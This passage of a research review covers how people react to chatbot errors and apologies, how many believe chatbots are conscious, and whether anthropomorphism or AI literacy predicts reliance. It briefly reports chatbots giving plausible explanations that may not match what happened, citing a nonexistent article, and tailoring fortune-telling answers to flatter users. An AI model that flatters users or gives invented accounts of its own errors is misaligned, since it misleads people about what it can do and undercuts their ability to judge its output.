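Chatbots often apologise when a user points out an error, and the apology may include an explanation that the user can adopt. To find out which apologies people prefer, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (*Who's Sorry Now*, 2025) showed 162 people on Prolific three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot got a reservation time wrong. In another, it cited a nonexistent article. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

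Participants chose between two apologies at a time. There were three types, which were a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, and an apology that acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused. The same correction followed each time, and Alice was always satisfied with it.

| Error | Explanation in the apology | Which apology people preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reservation time | The chatbot had not allowed for the time zone | The explanation |
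| Gendered career advice | The training data contain historical stereotypes | The one that acknowledged the harm |
| Invented article | The chatbot follows patterns in its training data without checking | No clear preference |

The explanation was the favourite overall, and about half of those who chose it said they liked being told the reason. It did worse when the error was offensive, because some people took it as an excuse. With the invented article, the problem was that the explanation, though broadly accurate, applied just as much to the replacement article that came with it, so a user who took it seriously would have to doubt the replacement too.

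People's preference for explanations is a concern given what Erdal found. An explanation such as "I didn't account for the time zone" is reassuring, specific and easy to believe, but a language model could produce it whether or not it describes what happened. Users who prefer apologies with such explanations may form a tidy theory of the error without getting any better at predicting the next one.

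Participants also said they would trust the chatbot's next answer more after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the gendered advice. Their ratings of how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot did not differ reliably between the three errors. After the invented article, about 20% of comments said trust would depend on how the chatbot did in future, and 15% described using it differently. However, Ashktorab and colleagues used only one example of each error, and a time-zone mix-up is easy to understand and forgive. Participants were also imagining their reactions to someone else's conversation.

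### What people do afterwards

Most people who notice false output go on using the chatbot. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 54% continued to use ChatGPT, 39% cut back and 7% decided to stop. The true share who stop is probably higher, because the survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had quit earlier.

People who rated their knowledge of language models as extensive or expert tended to keep using ChatGPT, while those who rated their knowledge lower were more inclined to cut back. This fits the contrast that Rapp and colleagues found, as people who expect errors have less reason to be put off by one. But the choice to continue or cut back was most strongly associated with whether people found ChatGPT worth talking to. People who checked every answer tended to use it less, perhaps because checking takes up the time that a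 chatbot is supposed to save.

Eight interviewees had cut back on using ChatGPT for the task where it had failed. One had gone back to Google "after an initial enthusiasm". Three others had carried on as before because they gave it only simple tasks where they could easily spot a mistake. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on how much depended on it.

Four people lost trust after meeting errors, but three came to trust ChatGPT more as they saw what it was good for, including two who had distrusted it at first. One of these two, a university lecturer, began checking its answers only after she first caught a mistake. She then used it less for the task it had done badly, yet trusted it more overall than when she started. This increase was not a recovery, because her trust was already low before the error. If she were asked only how much she trusted ChatGPT, her answer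 would show the increase but not the checking or the narrower use.

The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said that when a chatbot failed, they most often prompted it again, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Some broke the task into steps or added detail. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried a different chatbot, or took an imperfect answer and fixed it themselves. One stopped correcting a chatbot once it had got basic things wrong more than twice, and another gave up within 15 to 20 minutes on a task that was not working.

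These repairs often work without the user learning why. If a new chat gives a good answer, the old one may have become too long, the new prompt may have been clearer, or the model may have produced different words by chance. The user has no reason to find out which, because they already have what they wanted. The same success can therefore support a belief that the chatbot was confused, that it needed a rest, or that the user has become better at prompting.

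Users' beliefs can also keep them from trying to repair a failed conversation. Five of the 16 people had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks, and all five tended to abandon a conversation that went wrong. Several had not known that they could tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for this. The interface contributes to the problem. In a second study by Sharma and colleagues, 20 people gave more and better feedback when ChatGPT had added prompts and tools for commenting on its answers than when they used the ordinary version.

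### A year of students' chats

The 36 students' chat histories record what they typed, in order, for up to a year, so they don't depend on memory as interviews do. Ammari and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 10,536 messages into categories, then used a regression to predict each student's ChatGPT use in a given week from what had happened in their chats the week before.

| More of this in one week | Change in interactions the next week |
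| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT apologised | +30.8 |
| The student asked for help applying a theory | +17.5 |
| The student had ChatGPT edit some writing | +9.2 |
| ChatGPT gave unintended or inconsistent answers | −9.4 |
| The student asked for clarification | −10.0 |
| The student expressed frustration | −11.9 |
| ChatGPT stated a limitation | −12.0 |
| The student revised a prompt | −12.6 |

Each number corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a category usually varied from week to week. Ammari and colleagues propose that students get a particular satisfaction, "repair gratification", from seeing an error acknowledged and corrected. On this view, a corrected mistake can encourage continued use more than an answer that was right the first time.

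The data only weakly support that conclusion. ChatGPT usually apologises because a student has complained or corrected it, so apologies, frustration and revised prompts tend to occur in the same weeks. When predictors rise and fall together, a regression can give one a large positive coefficient and the others negative ones even if none has much effect by itself. Weeks with many apologies probably also have many messages, perhaps because of an assignment that continues into the next week. An apology without a correction did not satisfy anyone. One student debugging assembly code got an apology on every turn but never got working code.

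A second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, is even weaker. It has 23 predictors for 36 students, and it treats the day a student donated their history as the day they stopped using ChatGPT, although some presumably continued.

The two papers also differ on whether it helps when a chatbot admits a limit. In the 2026 paper, Ammari and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduced trust more than admitted limits did, because students usually continued the conversation after the chatbot admitted one. In the regression, however, admitted limits were associated with at least as large a fall in use as inconsistent answers were. Since both papers analyse the same 36 students, the disagreement comes from the method. Continuing a conversation and returning the next week are different outcomes, and neither directly measures trust.

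Individual chats show why an average may be misleading here. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question as if it were the applicant, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book, learned that it could not see images, replied "dumbass" and left. ChatGPT told both students about a limitation, but only the first could get help by rewording the request.

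Some students worked out practical rules. One who had asked ChatGPT to solve an equation added the missing starting value, and others learned to type "continue" when it stopped halfway through some code. These are functional theories. A student can use the "continue" rule, for example, without knowing that the software limits the length of each reply. One student explained a failure in human terms, asking why ChatGPT had not remembered what they had told it earlier. The conversation had grown longer than the amount of text the model could take in.

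Ammari and colleagues describe this as students developing AI literacy through practice. Most of their examples show a student adjusting within one conversation, so they are not evidence that the lesson lasted. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT several times during the period, and the analysis does not separate the effects of those changes from what the students learned. The students also could not tell from a reply whether a prompt had started working because they had become better users or because the model was newer.

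### When experience leaves a theory in place

Some uses of a chatbot, such as fortune-telling, rarely produce a clear failure. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 posts about chatbot fortune-telling from the Chinese platforms RedNote and Weibo, and interviewed 20 people who had tried it. Users typically gave a chatbot such as DeepSeek their date and time of birth, told it to act as a master of a traditional fortune-telling system, and asked about love, work or exams.

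About a third of the posts (34%) expressed surprise that a prediction had matched reality, and many of these users took the coincidence as confirmation. One user who had lost a ring read DeepSeek's suggestion that it was near water, a description that fits many places in a home, and found it in the kitchen sink. Another got a job offer in the month the chatbot had named. The researchers attribute this partly to confirmation bias, in which people notice and remember what fits their beliefs, and partly to the Barnum effect, in which a general statement seems personal because the reader supplies the details.

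Predictions like these are hard to disprove, yet more posts were sceptical (36%) than trusting (28%), and another 6% expressed outright distrust. Posts are a skewed sample, though, because people are more likely to share a lucky hit than a miss. Users commonly suspected that the chatbot was being nice on purpose. A definite error could also undermine their trust, as when one interviewee saw that the chatbot had got her age wrong and thought it foolish.

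During the interviews, 17 people asked a chatbot for a prediction about their own lives. Before and after the prediction, they rated their confidence in an outcome or how likely they were to make a decision. The ratings changed by an average of 9.5 points out of 100, and five people's did not change. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice. People more often reported changing the timing of an action than the action itself. One person who was thinking of leaving a job stayed after the chatbot advised against resigning that year, but the advice matched worries they already had.

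Lin and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 noticed the chatbot adapting its answers to their tone and hopes. Two of them expected or welcomed this because it gave them confidence. A user who mainly wants comfort does not see flattery or a wrong prediction as a breakdown. Users can therefore hold an accurate theory of the chatbot (that it tells people what they want to hear) and still use it, or even use it for that reason.

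Experience can also change what people think of one chatbot while leaving their view of AI largely unchanged. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and the others did not. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic view of what it could do.

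Little of this carried over to other AI. Fear of AI in medicine also fell, but fear of its more abstract or speculative uses did not, and people's hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same. This is reasonable, since a few minutes with a chatbot provide little evidence about how a government might use AI. The conversation was short and the experience was new to many participants, so the result may not hold over years of use.

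The reduced fear contrasts with the unease that Rapp and colleagues found among people using the same generation of ChatGPT. Their participants had received meaningless replies, while Schmidt and colleagues tested an ordinary short conversation. Whether a first encounter reassures or alarms people may depend largely on whether the chatbot breaks down during it, though only an experiment that randomly assigned newcomers to conversations with or without a breakdown could confirm that.

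## Whether people who see a mind in a chatbot rely on it more

A common worry is that people who think chatbots are conscious will trust them too much. The University of Waterloo, describing a survey by one of its psychologists, warns that excessive trust could lead to emotional dependence, less contact with other people and over-reliance on AI for critical decisions. Shevlin (2026) adds in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that users who wrongly see a mind in an AI companion may trust it when they shouldn't and neglect the people around them.

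The worry that people will rely more on a chatbot if they see a mind in it is plausible, since people tend to trust someone who seems to understand them. But seeing a mind in a chatbot can mean believing that it can feel or believing that it knows what it is talking about, and a person can believe one without the other. For example, people think babies are conscious and calculators are not, but they rely on calculators to do sums.

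Psychologists similarly distinguish two dimensions of mind attribution. Gray, Gray and Wegner found them in 2007 by statistically grouping people's ratings of many mental capacities. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) calls them intelligence (reasoning, memory, planning) and experience (fear, happiness, pleasure). In that paper's experiment, participants rated ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants who gave it a higher rating on either dimension also tended to rate it as more conscious, but the link with experience was stronger.

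When a study reports a single score for "mind", a high score may mean that people think the AI can feel, not necessarily that they think it gives good answers. In the four experiments of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a standard measure of mind perception correlated very strongly with how sentient, or able to feel, an AI seemed (r = .84 to .89).

### How many people think chatbots are conscious

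Survey estimates of how many people see a mind in AI range from about one in ten to three in four, largely because the surveys asked different questions. In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them), and the later experiment used the same question. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the chance that any AI system has subjective experience. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, asked directly whether sentient AI exists. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the institute's earlier results, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports those from late 2024.

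Two international surveys asked people about their own conversations with AI. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, then rate it. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world whether an AI had ever seemed to understand their emotions or to be conscious. Agnew, its research director, reports the answers, and the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives the survey's date.

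| Source | Date and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues | 2021 and 2023, US adults | Is any AI sentient now? | About 20% yes |
| University of Waterloo | July 2023, 300 US adults | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 67% above 1 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024, 825 US adults | What is the chance that AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5% |
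| Colombatto and colleagues | July and August 2024, 410 US adults | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 57% above 1 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | August to October 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries | How conscious was the chatbot, on a five-point scale? | 75% chose one of the top two points |
| Pauketat and colleagues | November and December 2024, 1,099 US adults | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
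| Agnew | May 2025, 1,023 people worldwide | Has an AI ever seemed to understand your emotions or be conscious? | 36% yes |

The larger figures overstate how many people firmly believe this. The 57% includes even people who answered 2 out of 100, and half of all participants answered 6 or less. Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 AI researchers, whose median answer was 1%, not far below the public's 5%. The means were much higher, at 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, because a minority in each group thought subjective experience quite likely.

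The 75% figure comes from people who were shown the word "conscious". When the same participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Some may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive, especially as the survey ran in nine languages.

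The 36% is also hard to interpret because the question combined feeling understood with seeming conscious. A person can also have such a moment without believing afterwards that the AI is conscious. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the result as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious.

None of these surveys shows belief rising through 2024. On the scale from 1 to 100, ChatGPT's average consciousness rating fell from 25.6 in 2023 to 21.5 in 2024, though Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the samples differed. The Sentience Institute ran its survey again in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from that wave. The 2025 Global Dialogues question differs too much from the earlier ones to extend the trend.

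The share of people who believe that sentient AI exists also depends on where researchers recruit them. Pauketat and colleagues surveyed a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, the site that many chatbot experiments use. Only 11% of them said that sentient AI exists, compared with 17% of the nationally representative sample. More of them had talked with a robot or an AI (64%, compared with 29%). Colombatto and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their participants were probably more sceptical about chatbot minds than the American public.

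How conscious a chatbot seems may depend little on how much it seems to know. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier study in which people read dialogues with language models. Self-reflection and emotional expression affected how conscious a model seemed more than apparent knowledge did, and the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people what would convince them that a chatbot was conscious, more chose unprompted questions that suggest curiosity (58%) or learning over time (54%) than statements of empathy (37%). The two studies' findings on emotional language conflict, perhaps because people are poor judges of what would sway them.

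### Taking advice about country populations

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT trust it more by measuring how they used advice. Each of the 410 participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental capacities, ten related to intelligence and ten to experience.

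People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more often, and the correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10). The researchers had enlarged their sample after an inconclusive first analysis, which makes ordinary significance tests less dependable, so their Bayes factors deserve more weight. These showed that the results were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The researchers could not determine whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative.

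The two dimensions of mind attribution, intelligence and experience (the capacity to feel), had opposite associations with advice-taking. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who attributed little experience to it, as most did, ten extra points for intelligence went with about three percentage points more advice-taking. The association with experience was weaker. Among people who thought ChatGPT equally intelligent, those who thought it more capable of feeling tended to take slightly less advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, which would be a drawback in answering a question about populations.

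This may explain the result for consciousness. If people who call ChatGPT conscious tend to credit it with both more intelligence and more feeling, the two associations could largely cancel out.

People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did, however, report more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25). The correlation with stated trust on the population task was weaker (r = 0.11), and the Bayesian analysis of it was inconclusive. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have seemed to support the worry that people who see a mind in a chatbot rely on it more. People who reported more trust on the population task did take more advice (r = 0.58), but trust "in general" may bring to mind conversations that have nothing to do with looking up facts.

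The experiment shows who took more advice, but not who relied on it too much. Participants got 62.7% of their first answers right, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. They disagreed with the advice on 38.6% of questions and switched in 58.3% of those cases. They ended with 63.1% right, which was not a reliable improvement. Each question had only two answers, so either the participant or the advice was right whenever they disagreed, and the averages can give a rough estimate of how well people chose when to switch.

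| When the person and the advice disagreed | Cases per 100 questions | Switches to the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice was right | 19.2 | 11.4 (60%) |
| The person was right | 19.4 | 11.1 (57%) |

Participants adopted about 60% of the correct advice but resisted only about 43% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their mistakes hardly affected their scores, because always following the advice would have scored about the same as always ignoring it. The same willingness to switch could help them if the adviser were much better, or harm them if it were much worse.

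Participants did not become more cautious as errors accumulated. They switched in 56.9% of disagreements in the first half and 59.6% in the second, and those who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it more. But the task gave them little chance to learn. They received feedback only on whether they had noticed ChatGPT's choice, so they could spot its errors only if they already knew the right answer.

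The study also cannot show that seeing intelligence in a chatbot causes people to take its advice. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT might rate it as intelligent and follow its advice because of those answers, without the rating having any effect. Chen and colleagues' randomised test of a companion video offers some evidence on cause. The video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities but left agreement with the chatbot about the same. The two kinds of rating may have had opposite effects on agreement, or neither may have had much effect.

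### Making the chatbot seem more human

Another way to test cause and effect is to change the chatbot itself. Cohn and colleagues did this in an early experiment, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), with 2,165 US adults and a system that imitated an LLM. Participants submitted 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but half the participants also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Some participants saw the answers introduced with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found".

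The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers.

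As in the study of population questions, comparing people gave a different result from changing what they saw. People who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but adding a voice, which made it seem more human-like, did not raise trust ratings. Part of the link may therefore reflect a tendency of some people to give high ratings on both. The experiment measured only ratings, and nobody had to act on an answer.

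A later paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the same two cues with 1,530 US adults. The voice again made the system seem more human-like and accurate, and "I" again had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like and less trustworthy than older people did, but the cues affected all the generations similarly. The design is so similar to the first paper's that the two may share participants, so this may not be an independent replication.

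Schimmelpfennig and colleagues let people hold a real conversation with a chatbot and then measured trust with money. In their second experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person, varied its reply speed, used informal language, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a picture of a robot and kept to a neutral, factual style. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

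Participants then played a trust game, in which a player decides how much to hand to a partner who may or may not give any back. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions of the chatbot, and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no difference. However, they wrote more to the human-like one. A chatbot can therefore hold people's attention for longer without gaining more of this kind of trust.

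This is good evidence against a general effect of human-like design, but weaker evidence about belief in consciousness. The human-like version seemed more human-like overall than the plain one, but no more conscious, intelligent or competent, so the experiment changed the chatbot's manner without changing the belief at issue. A trust game also tests whether people expect fair treatment, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs to judge whether the answer is correct.

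The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised stated trust and made people more inclined to use the AI again. In Japan, the version with a human-like appearance but a factual manner lowered both. These comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did vary how competent a chatbot seemed, and found a large effect on trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 115 people in Los Angeles, mostly students, talked to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for half of them, and its cognitive empathy (working out what a person feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) for the others. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed when a trait went from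 its lowest to its highest setting.

| Trait | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No reliable change |

Competence made people trust the chatbot more without making it seem more human, while a show of shared feeling made it seem more human without increasing trust. This matches the pattern for intelligence and experience in the population task. But the comparison somewhat favors competence over warmth, because the researchers had instructed the least competent version to perform badly, which gave people good reason to distrust it. Most of the effect of competence came between the lowest and middle settings. Participants also rated every combination of settings in turn, which may have drawn their attention to the differences.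 As in Cohn's experiments, the results are ratings, not decisions.

### Emotional advice and companion chatbots

Questions about populations have little to do with feelings, so they may be a poor guide to how people rely on chatbots for personal advice. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner might want an adviser who knows what heartbreak is like, so believing that a chatbot can feel could be a reason to listen to it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that experience may matter more than intelligence in advice about relationships or mental health.

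People rated a mental health chatbot's advice higher after Pataranutaporn and colleagues told them the chatbot cared, which offers some support for this idea. But these were ratings, not decisions, and a caring chatbot is not quite the same as a conscious one.

Kadambi and colleagues compared topics by assigning people to talk about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. They conclude that personal topics made the chatbot seem more human-like and brought people closer to it, but their detailed results give this little support. The topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no two topics differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. With four topics and two versions of the experiment, each group had only about 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

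Many users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI look to them for company or romance. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how often they used such apps, on an eight-level scale from never to more than once a day. Each step up was associated with a 4.5-point higher rating of ChatGPT's consciousness and 2.3 percentage points less advice-taking. More frequent use of ordinary chatbots was not reliably associated with either measure.

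The group most inclined to see a conscious ChatGPT was therefore less inclined to follow it, contrary to the worry that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people rely on it more. But this analysis was exploratory, and at least half of the participants had never used a companion app. It also measured how companion users treated advice about populations that supposedly came from ChatGPT. They might respond differently to a companion they have talked to every night for a year, especially if the advice is about their own lives.

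Companion users' statements about their chatbots are also hard to interpret. Shevlin distinguishes ironic attributions of a mind, like those people make to characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which they would stand by if asked. A Replika user who says that the chatbot missed them may be playing along, may mean it, or may not be sure. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was conscious, clearly meant it, since he sought legal representation for the model. Most users never do anything that shows so clearly what they believe.

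Shevlin also connects companion relationships with cases involving psychosis and suicide, in which the user's belief that the chatbot was conscious often played a part. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but they can't show whether believers in general rely on chatbots more, because the news doesn't cover believers who come to no harm.

A better test would first separately measure how much intelligence and how much capacity for experience users of companion chatbots attribute to them. It would then ask these users about a real decision, let them discuss it with their own chatbot, and record whether they changed their minds. This would measure reliance but not over-reliance, since such decisions rarely have a correct answer.

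People can also rely on a chatbot emotionally without seeing a mind in it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, 67% of people used AI for emotional support at least monthly, but only 36% had ever felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious. If the two figures describe the same population, at least 30% of people sought support from AI every month without ever having felt this. One in five said they would rely on AI for emotional support even if they knew it wasn't "genuine". Telling these people that a chatbot has no feelings probably wouldn't change how much they use it.

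## Whether beliefs about how chatbots work predict over-reliance and under-reliance

The Searchlight poll found that many Americans held the database belief, but it did not test whether people who misunderstand how chatbots work rely on them too much, or whether explaining the technology would help. The metaphors Cheng and colleagues collected explained only a few percent of the variance in trust.

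A direct test would give people different theories of the same system and then record how they respond to its mistakes. One experiment comes close to this, and its result contradicted what the researchers expected.

### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Before they wrote, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to watch a four-minute video on how to use an AI writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model generates possible continuations of the text, that software filters them, and that different opening sentences lead to different suggestions.

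The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggestions for what to write next, and the researchers had planted one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected people who understood the system to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
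| Correct answers to three questions about its workings | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Flawed suggestions, as a share of those accepted | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating of how easy it was to use, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

Instead, the people who had learned how it works left more errors in their letters, as measured by the writing checker Grammarly. The difference was moderate (d = 0.67, or two-thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more flawed suggestions per word. The share of accepted suggestions that were flawed did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .084), and the researchers had not planned to analyse it in detail. The letters were otherwise about equally good.

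Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that learning how the assistant works may have made it seem more competent and so encouraged too much trust. The video may have contributed by telling viewers that software filters the suggestions. This could sound like quality control, but the filter only removed duplicates and blocked content.

These results don't establish that understanding makes people careless. Two-thirds of the group that learned only how to use the assistant were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = .073). They report no such adjustment for the errors Grammarly found in the finished letters. Some of those errors were people's own, since they wrote about 60% of their letters themselves.

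A pilot with eight people had also found the opposite. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who knew only how to use the assistant, compared with 11% for people who also knew how it worked. With groups this small, a few careless writers can change the result.

Both groups were also fairly careful. They chose flawed suggestions much less often than the roughly 40% expected from random picks. All the participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes.

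The experiment is also a weak test of the database belief. One of the three questions asked whether the assistant bases its suggestions on what is likely to come next. Three-quarters of the people who had heard no explanation already answered correctly, and the explanation did not reliably raise that share. The groups differed mainly in what they knew about the filter and about a box for typing instructions, neither of which would help anyone spot a spelling mistake. An accurate theory of language models might even lead people to look for factual errors instead, since these models usually spell well and are more likely to get a fact wrong.

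The experiment provides no evidence that explaining the mechanism improves oversight, and only tentative evidence that it does harm. The machine video that Chen and colleagues tested did not change overall agreement with a chatbot either.

### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more willing to use AI. It also reports a survey of 301 people, in which 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would be keener on it and 17% predicted the opposite.

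The tests had 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The longer one covered where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The size of the link varied a good deal between studies. The last column below is calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Variance explained by the literacy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | 5% |
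| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools over six months | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Favourable views of AI products and companies | 0.5% |

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. A person who doesn't know how a program could write a funny story may be awed that it can, and that awe makes them want to use it. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. In the study that measured these views, they also rated AI as less capable than people with higher scores did and were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

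If this explanation is right, the link should depend on the task, because people aren't amazed when a computer does arithmetic. In the seventh study, people with lower scores were more inclined than those with higher scores to prefer AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, but the pattern reversed for tasks that don't.

These findings don't show that people with low AI literacy accept more wrong answers. Tully and colleagues measured preferences, intentions and reported use, and someone can use a chatbot every day and still check everything it writes. The scale given to undergraduates came closest to measuring over-reliance. Its top option was to submit the chatbot's text as written, and the next was to check the facts first. But the assignments were hypothetical, and the analysis combined willingness to use the chatbot and willingness to skip checking into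 one average. Believing that AI is less capable might even give people a reason to check more.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) instead starts from the expectation that literacy changes how people use AI, not how much. It proposes that students with higher literacy will verify and evaluate more and be less likely to depend on the model. This is compatible with what Tully and colleagues found, since people with low literacy could both use AI more and check it less, but showing that would require measuring both in the same people.

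These studies also can't show whether AI literacy causes anything, because none of them varied it experimentally. People who know more about AI tend to know more in general (r = .51 in the study of online workers). Tully and colleagues found that AI literacy remained a predictor after they adjusted for general knowledge, enthusiasm for technology, desire for autonomy and gender, but other differences could still be responsible. They warn that demystifying AI might reduce its appeal, though neither of the two experiments that explained a system to randomly chosen people found evidence of this.

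Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that undergraduates with better programming knowledge used AI advice more effectively (r = .37). Students who enjoy thinking hard about problems also used it more effectively, with a correlation of about the same size. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only its judgement, without highlighting or written reasoning, the online participants over-relied on it at a rate of 75.5% and the tutors at a lower but still high 66.0%. This result is also correlational, because it compares existing groups. The likely explanation is that people who know a subject can spot mistakes in it whatever they believe about the AI, as when a programmer sees that a line of code is wrong.

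### The machine heuristic and the "theory of machine"

Some beliefs about chatbots are general beliefs about machines. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people. It works well for calculators, and people who have used them all their lives may apply it to chatbots without thinking.

In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants in two studies consistently judged AI to be driven by reason and humans by emotion. One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, who rated their own AI literacy at 2 out of 5, took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". Tully and colleagues' results also fit this view of AI as rational. Across 26 tasks, their participants leaned more towards AI for those that other people had rated as objective.

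The heuristic could produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. A person who thinks machines are good with facts and bad with feelings might accept a false statistic from a chatbot and dismiss its sound advice about a quarrel. This is only an inference, because the studies above measured what people think or prefer, not how they respond to right and wrong answers.

Psychologists use a broader term, "theory of machine", for people's lay theories of how human and algorithmic judgement differ. The name echoes "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* discusses the limits of theory of machine. Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, studied advice from ChatGPT with theory of machine in mind.

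According to a poster by Koop (2024), 472 university students answered ten questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how many football pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. They made an estimate, saw one that GPT-3.5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their own. The researchers varied whether an explanation came with the advice and whether students could interact with the system, which meant pressing a button for more information. They calculated how far each student moved towards the advice:

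weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

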